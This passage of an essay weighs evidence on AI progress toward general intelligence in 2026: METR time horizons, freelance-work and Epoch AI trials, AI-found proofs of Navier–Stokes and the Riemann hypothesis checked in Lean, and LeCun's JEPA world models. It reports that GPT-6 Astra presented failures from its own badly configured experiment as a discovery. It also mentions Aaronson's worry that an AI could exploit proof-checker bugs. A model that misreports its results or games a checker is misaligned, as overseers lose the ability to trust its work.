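That points to the summer of 2029, near the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave, 2027 to 2031.

Progress has been faster than the seven-month trend, which implied a horizon of 2.7 hours a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by then. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she called her forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

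A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that growth in time horizons had sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of spending on compute, a concern much like Ord's. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. If that continues, two more doublings would bring month-long tasks within reach in the spring of 2027. Some forecasts of AGI rely on extrapolations like this one.

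A horizon rises whenever any part of a system improves, including its pretraining, reinforcement learning and harness. The trend therefore supports the broad reading of "scaling alone" but offers little evidence about the narrow one.

### METR's cautions

The original tasks became too easy. Most of them took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A model's horizon is hard to estimate with few long tasks that it might fail, and the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

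*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

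Even on software, succeeding half the time is not enough for most employers. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates for the best public models in early 2026, which were about 12 hours at 50 percent success and only 1.5 hours at 80 percent. Putting those two figures into the formula gives b = 2/3, which implies these chances of success:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
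|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |
| 167 hours | 15% |

On the same curve, a 99 percent chance of success requires a task of less than a minute. That figure is only a rough estimate, because the curve is least reliable at its ends. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, since measuring one would take a great many very short tasks. Reviewers also judged that at least 16 percent of the runs the software had passed on tasks longer than eight hours were not legitimate successes.

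Outsiders have checked METR's statistics. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons were much less stable, since a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore take a model across that whole range, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked, but it can't explain the fast growth of 2026, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

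The choice of tasks matters more than the statistics. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Real freelance projects

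The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is closer to ordinary paid work. It consists of projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. The index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200.

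An AI agent gets the client's brief and has to produce the finished files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
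| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

The first figure comes from Jones (2025), *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, and the next two, both from 2026, come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic published the last figure in its announcement of Fable 5.2, along with scores of about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

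The Center for AI Safety tested newer models with a stronger harness in mid-2026. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the first round of tests probably understated what the models could do. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent still supports the broad reading, which allows for better harnesses, but part of it came from testing the models more fairly.

The index also shows that software horizons were at first poor predictors of performance on other work. Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours, almost exactly the length of the median project. If that horizon had applied to these projects, Opus 4.6 would have completed around half of the 240, but it completed 10.

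A researcher on the index, interviewed in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), attributed this to poor reliability. She said the agents could do parts of a project but seldom finished all of it properly. She gave the example of an attractive window design that no client would pay for because its dimensions are wrong.

Each project counts equally toward the 41.3 percent rate, whatever it pays, and somebody had already found the client and written a clear brief. The rate therefore does not mean that AI can replace 41 percent of freelancers. Epoch AI expects high scores on tests like this to change jobs by moving people from doing the work to delegating it.

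### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Employees get less guidance than freelancers who work from a written brief. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's regular work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather the context they needed and use tools.

Graders scored the results against a rubric listing what Epoch AI expects when a person does the task. A score of 100 percent would mean that the organisation could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. Managers would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

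Some of the mistakes would worry a manager more than the score. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions could be exact.

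Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model that can't recognise the better of two reports will have trouble improving its own, and would make a poor grader for training other models.

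Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores therefore predicted poorly which model would be more useful at work. The 17-point gap also makes it less likely that the remaining faults come from the general design of language models, since both systems are of the same broad kind.

The finding that no model met the standard should be read with caution, because Epoch AI had removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops tasks once models pass them, models will keep failing it for as long as any hard tasks remain. Epoch AI's test was also small, and it comes from a single organisation.

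An all-or-nothing standard can also hide progress, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic. If a task has 20 independent requirements, a model that meets each one 82 percent of the time will meet them all only 2 percent of the time. At 99 percent per requirement, it would meet them all 82 percent of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, but a model could still go from useless to acceptable fairly quickly.

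### Do the tools make people faster?

AI can also be useful without finishing a job alone. In early 2025 METR tested this kind of help in a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

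The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the programmers used older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR considered them unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers declined to take part, or withheld tasks, to avoid working without AI.

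METR has since piloted a design that avoids this problem by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched in 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The newer model was more useful, at least for a task with an exact measure of success.

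The lasting finding of the 2025 trial is that the programmers badly misjudged their own speed, so people's impressions of how much AI helps them are weak evidence for either side.

### A lag or a missing ability

Supporters of scaling can explain these results as a lag. In METR's data, the 80 percent horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50 percent horizon, and in early 2026 it was eight times shorter. An eightfold increase takes three doublings, or about 11 months at 3.6 months each, so by then models should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks where they now succeed half the time. The freelance projects fit a similar delay. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the 12-hour software tasks, and nine months later Fable 5.2 could complete 41 percent of projects with a median of 11.5 hours.

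Critics reply that some jobs need abilities that longer horizons do not measure. One is judgement about what is worth doing, which METR's evaluation designs and Epoch AI's research tasks both required. Another is learning on the job. METR's timings come from contractors who are new to the project, so even a very long horizon would show only that a model can match a newcomer. Employees become more valuable as they learn what their colleagues want, while a model with fixed parameters has to rely on notes. Hendrycks and colleagues include this kind of continual learning in their definition of general intelligence.

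Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers evidence that the gap is growing. He compares the length of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. However, the estimated horizons are converted from Epoch AI's index, not measured by METR, and staff may give a model harder work as it improves.

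Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, takes a position between the two, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that the model's gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

A longer time horizon on METR's software tasks would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with long timelines should revise their assumptions once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. A critic could accept that result and still doubt that AI can do work that lacks a clear specification.

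A better test would track several generations of models on two sets of equally long tasks, one that software can score and one that only experienced people can judge. If scores on the second set rise at the same pace as scores on the first, a fixed number of months behind, the lag explanation is right. If they level off while scores on the first set keep rising, something is missing. The testers would have to keep the tasks secret and unchanged, including the ones that models had already passed.

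Testing whether a model can learn on the job requires a different experiment. A manager could give one released model the same job for three months, correct its work every day, and count the corrections. A good new employee needs far fewer corrections by the third month. If the model does too, using only its notes, the critics' case for a new learning method becomes much weaker. If the count falls only when the developer releases a new version, the critics are right that the model itself is not learning from the work.

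## The mathematical proofs of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems were proving some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, while no leading model could meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Mathematics differs from most paid work because a computer can check every step of a finished proof. People who disagree about what the proofs mean for AGI mostly disagree about how much this difference explains the uneven results.

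### From benchmark problems to open ones

Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, with several hundred unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Many would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each has a definite answer, such as a very large number, that software can check and a model is unlikely to guess. The best models solved about 2 percent of the problems at launch and 94 percent by September 2026. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, so OpenAI's own scores call for some caution.

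Open problems are a better test, because their answers cannot be in a model's training data. Williams starts the record with OpenAI's announcement on 20 May 2026 that a language model had resolved a question of Paul Erdős's about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed.

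OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. On 6 October the company released 706 significant results at once, by Williams's count; *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports 722 manuscripts. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. AI also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns waves, and VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. It disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

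### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes over time. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows such a force.

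Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the work. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other major problems. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000.

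The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Those tokens would cost about $6.5 million at Astra's public price, which Willison uses to estimate the cost of the whole effort. The agents used another 170 billion tokens on the other problems, but OpenAI announced no other Millennium Prize solution from the effort.

OpenAI's mathematicians chose the problems and directed the agents, but the company describes the solution as AI-generated. The rumour also helped by suggesting that a solution was within reach and worth spending millions of dollars to find.

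The rumour came from the work of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thought anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

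If the model did learn from those sessions, the proof is weaker evidence of what it could find unaided. But even with a hint, finding a different argument in four days would be a considerable achievement.

Little is public about the model. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that OpenAI considers it more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also mentioned a "step change" in the model's performance, but outsiders can't tell whether that came from more compute, better practice problems or a new idea.

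### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number x, about one number in every ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up those chances for every number up to a million predicts about 78,600 primes, and the true count is 78,498. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, states the hypothesis as the claim that the error in such predictions never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, a complex function whose zeros determine the size of the errors.

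Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz, says he started from a simplified version of the problem, where he wanted to combine two very different ideas, one of them new. He steered the work towards a part of the real problem with a similar structure, and from there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the argument repeatedly applies a construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts when the sum over primes has length X. Alpöge expected this idea to astonish other mathematicians. He also admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics Claude used.

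Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with a result from OpenAI's October release, so he and Claude were partly building on another company's AI. The Claude model was unreleased, according to Häggström, and little else about it is public.

Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close to a proof. Williams reports that mathematicians are studying his unfinished draft of about 900 pages, which he wrote without AI.

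### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, both a mathematical statement and its proof are code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, starting from a few axioms. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. A new proof can build on the definitions and theorems already in mathlib.

A valid proof is worthless if it proves the wrong statement, so people had to check more than the logic. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof one day after its release, on four grounds:

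- **The statement was right.** Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording. If the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.
- **The code compiled.** Dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines without errors.
- **The proof matched the statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with mathlib's version and found them identical.
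- **The logic was valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Aaronson had noted the day before that bugs in Lean's kernel had in the past let people prove that 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. He saw no sign of this in Alpöge's proof and bet that the proof would stand. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this concern because they come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. The testers also ran the checks on an exported copy that contained only data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

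Checking the finished proof was fast. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof checker con-leche checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker took 28 minutes. Human referees usually need months to check a major proof.

Understanding the argument will take much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still rests on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. But on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. All six checkers accepted it.

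### What people had expected

In a 2025 survey reported by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave about an 81 percent chance or more that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. AI solved one of the problems in 2026.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a surprise even after that. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported progress by Claude on a related question about primes but said the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

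The Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s as late as July and stood at around 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. Claude did no better when asked about a proof within 40 days, giving it a 0.05 percent chance and calling anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

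A prediction market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in about a week. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction.

### Marcus's reading and the replies

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Marcus argued that many people were misinterpreting it. He said that Alpöge's guidance was essential and that the work relied on symbolic tools, and both points also matter for his bet with Brundage. He added that proofs are easy to verify, while results in most other fields are not. He thinks the best comparison is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, which he considers an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

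Besides Alpöge's own account, Marcus has some evidence that human guidance mattered. OpenAI's September effort covered all the open Millennium problems, so it must have included the Riemann hypothesis, but the company announced no proof of it. Alpöge proved it with Claude eleven weeks later. His guidance may have made the difference, though the change of model could also have mattered.

Human guidance explains less about the other results. The Navier–Stokes agents took only four days, and OpenAI could hardly have devoted months of a leading mathematician's attention to each of about 700 results. So Marcus may be right about the hardest problems, but AI can evidently solve many others with less help.

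**Symbolic tools.** Marcus describes Lean as a symbolic system for solving problems. Lean can fill in some routine steps by itself, but it mainly checks steps that someone else proposes. In the Navier–Stokes case, the agents found their proof before Astra put it into Lean, which suggests that the neural network did most of the discovering. The agents may still have used Lean during their search.

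Lean makes AI's proofs much more trustworthy. Aaronson noted that AI researchers had retracted several results without a Lean certificate, but had not needed to retract any with one. Marcus can fairly cite this as evidence that neural networks still need symbolic tools to be reliable, but it doesn't count against the broad reading of "scaling alone", which allows tools.

Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude and OpenAI's models are general-purpose systems that also write software and answer questions about law. Calling the proof search "brute force" is also misleading. If each of 100 steps in a proof had only ten plausible options, there would be 10^100 possible sequences, and 130 billion tokens would cover a negligible share of them. The agents must have chosen their steps well, even if they also tried many.

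Other people have used chess and Go to make nearly the opposite point. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", meaning a turning point. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) prefers a comparison to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016 and which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. That comparison works only if the proof contains a surprising idea, and Claude's suggestion about the chain of theta lifts is the best candidate so far.

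Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis differs from the problems AI had solved earlier because people had named it for decades as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. After the earlier proofs, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

### Can language models only recombine text?

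In his title, Aaronson mocks the 2021 description of language models as "stochastic parrots". He added a note explaining the sarcasm because so many readers missed it.

The proofs refute the claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have written. No text contained a solution to these problems, and a random rearrangement of known arguments would almost never pass a proof checker. People's proofs also combine known definitions and rules of inference, so the fact that the models' proofs do this doesn't identify anything the models lack.

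It is less clear whether AI has produced deep new ideas. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no new techniques or concepts had emerged from the Riemann proof, and he complained that it was 250,000 pages long. Sernau's short version resolved the complaint about length three days later. Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas nobody had linked. If he was right, the proof should contain one or the other, but mathematicians still have to extract it and work out how much of it came from Alpöge.

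### Why cheap checking helps

Marcus's strongest point is about verification. Reinforcement learning requires grading each attempt, and a proof checker such as Lean can grade millions without human review. Lean is also hard to fool because it rejects a proof with even one bad step, whereas a grader that checks only a numerical answer rewards a model that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

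A checker can also give feedback on parts of a proof, which reduces the inefficiency that Toby Ord criticised in reinforcement learning. If a long proof has a thousand intermediate results, Lean can check each one separately.

The same feedback prevents errors from accumulating while a model works. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time:

| Method | Chance of failing a given step | Chance of completing the proof |
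|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step, no checker | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| Up to three attempts per step, with a checker | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model has already divided the proof into the right steps, which is often the hardest part. Even so, it shows how a system that often makes small mistakes can produce a very long proof with no errors. Neither company has disclosed how much of its model's training used Lean.

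A proof checker can reward only the properties it checks. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether people can read it or whether the theorem was worth proving. It accepted 17 million lines that no person could reasonably read.

### Fields with and without a checker

Several other fields have quick ways to check results, although most are weaker than Lean. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, including faster matrix multiplication, improved chip circuits, the translation of 500,000 lines of code into another programming language, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. A program can do much of the checking in all of these cases.

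| Field | How to check a result | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Run a proof checker | Whether the theorem matters and people can understand the proof |
| Programming | Run the code against tests | Errors that no test covers |
| Computer security | Try the attack on a test system | How much damage it would do elsewhere |
| Chip design | Simulate the circuit | Faults that the simulation leaves out |
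| Drug discovery | Run laboratory experiments and clinical trials | Rare or delayed effects, and each round can take months or years |
| Management, law and most writing | Ask experienced people | Whatever the judges overlook or disagree about |

Marcus and Yudkowsky largely agree about this pattern but draw opposite conclusions. Marcus expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to be of little use in business, biology or robotics. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that the proof doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. If he is right, AI could improve quickly by working only on problems it can check, and the improved systems might then handle other work better.

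The evidence so far is closer to Marcus's view. In September, GPT-6 Astra turned a proof about fluid flow into verified code in 17 hours, but in October, during Epoch AI's trial, it misidentified the failures of its own badly run experiment as a discovery. Williams also says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

A different model from Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, though, and outsiders have not tested that model on ordinary work. OpenAI could give it the research tasks from Epoch AI's trial and have the same managers judge the results. If it did much better than Astra on work that nobody can check automatically, that would be evidence of transfer and would considerably weaken Marcus's argument from verification.

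## Proposed alternatives: world models, continual learning and hybrid systems

If the methods behind the 2026 proofs don't carry over to work that nobody can check automatically, AGI will need something more. Several of the best-known critics of scaling have proposed candidates, and Yann LeCun has raised a billion dollars to build his. It is fair to judge these programmes by their results so far, as the critics judge scaling.

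### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

LeCun's most quoted objection concerns the way language models write, one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and nothing later can bring it back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

(1 − e)^n

If each token a language model generates has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that its answer is still free of errors is 37 percent after 100 tokens and 0.004 percent after 1,000. In 2023 LeCun called models that generate text one token at a time "exponentially diverging and doomed".

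Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that errors are neither equally likely at every token nor independent. They cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of tokens depend on distant context. These key tokens include factual claims and logical connectives. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest, which get easier to predict as the text grows. Their formula has separate error rates for the two kinds:

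P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens. The table below sets their error rate at 1 percent and ignores errors on the others.

| Length in tokens | Every token is key | 9% of tokens are key | √n tokens are key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 40% | 73% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% | 37% |

If key tokens are a fixed share of the text, LeCun's problem still occurs, but in longer texts. The optimistic conclusion holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis but have not fitted it to data.

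A better reply is that models can correct themselves. If a model catches and fixes 99 of every 100 mistakes, a 1 percent error rate per token falls to 0.01 percent, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about 90 percent of the time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses compounding errors but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. That assumption is reasonable when comparing an output with a reference text word by word, but not for a reasoning model that can abandon a bad approach before it answers.

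Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, because they stay in the text the model reads as it continues. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula, also not fitted to data, in which the chance of failing at step t is q(1 + c)^(t − 1). Here q is the chance of failing at the first step, and c is the proportional increase in that chance with each further step. If both are 1 percent, the chance of failure rises from 1 percent at the first step to 2.7 percent at the hundredth.

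LeCun was right that language models are more likely to go wrong in longer answers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models without tools failed even faster than his formula predicts. But he was wrong to conclude that they are doomed, since models now finish week-long software projects by testing their work as they go.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA model predicts an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what is in the scene, so it can leave out unpredictable details. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict the position of every blade of grass in a field, which is impossible and mostly useless.

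Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun is a co-author. Training repeats four steps:

1. The training program hides parts of a video clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into embeddings.
3. A second network, the predictor, guesses the embeddings of the hidden parts.
4. The program compares the guesses with the embeddings that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces from the whole clip, then adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.

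The slow copy is meant to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same embedding, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by LeCun, prevents collapse more simply, by penalising embeddings that don't spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks and remains competitive with them on a range of simple control tasks.

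To control a robot, Meta froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and data on the arm's movements. The predictor estimates how a given movement will change the embedding of the scene. Given a picture of the goal, the software tests hundreds of possible movements in the predictor and refines those whose predicted results are closest to the goal. The robot makes the best move, and the software repeats the process from the new scene. The system therefore literally has a world model, and it receives no reward or training for the particular task.

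### What JEPA has achieved

Assran and colleagues tested JEPA on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15 percent of trials with the cup and 10 percent with the box. A world model that generated video failed every pick-and-place trial and took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for JEPA.

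The tests were small, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers helped the system by giving it two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

V-JEPA 2 outperformed earlier systems at predicting from video what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five guesses 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for the previous best system, which used a language model and had eight times as many parameters. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

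In October 2026, a Meta team that did not include LeCun published a much larger version in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). The team trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. This time each task came with only one picture of the finished state. The comparison models, π0-FAST and π0.5, are vision-language-action models, which take written instructions and output robot movements.

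| Success on a real robot arm | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift it | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 27% | 40% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the models are not directly comparable because they received different kinds of instruction and training. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" rarely occurs in the robot data used to fine-tune it. JEPA avoids that problem by working from pictures of the goal, but people would much rather tell a robot to tidy a room than give it a photograph of the tidy room.

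RoboJEPA's prediction error also falls smoothly as training compute grows, and a formula fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the error of the larger ones. With around 10^20 training operations, models could move the arm to a target. They could steer around an obstacle at around 10^21, and push an object in roughly the right direction at 10^22. The predictor is a Transformer, as in large language models. So LeCun's programme rejects predicting words and pixels, but it doesn't reject scaling and may need a great deal of it.

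The largest RoboJEPA run used about a sixth of the compute that went into Chinchilla in 2022, so nobody has yet tested the idea at the scale of a leading language model. But more compute alone may not help much, because the fitted curve suggests that the error is already close to its floor with the current data and training method.

Errors also compound in JEPA. Assran and colleagues list this among their system's main limitations, since the predictor uses its own predictions as input when predicting several steps ahead. Zholus and colleagues reduced the problem by training on ten-step predictions instead of two-step ones. If training can make long predictions more reliable in a world model, it can probably do the same in a language model.

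### AMI Labs and the four-year-old

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, after 12 years leading its AI research. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. AMI is based in Paris, and its backers include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. In a statement quoted by the Singapore Economic Development Board, the company promises systems that predict "how actions lead to consequences" and can plan under real-world constraints.

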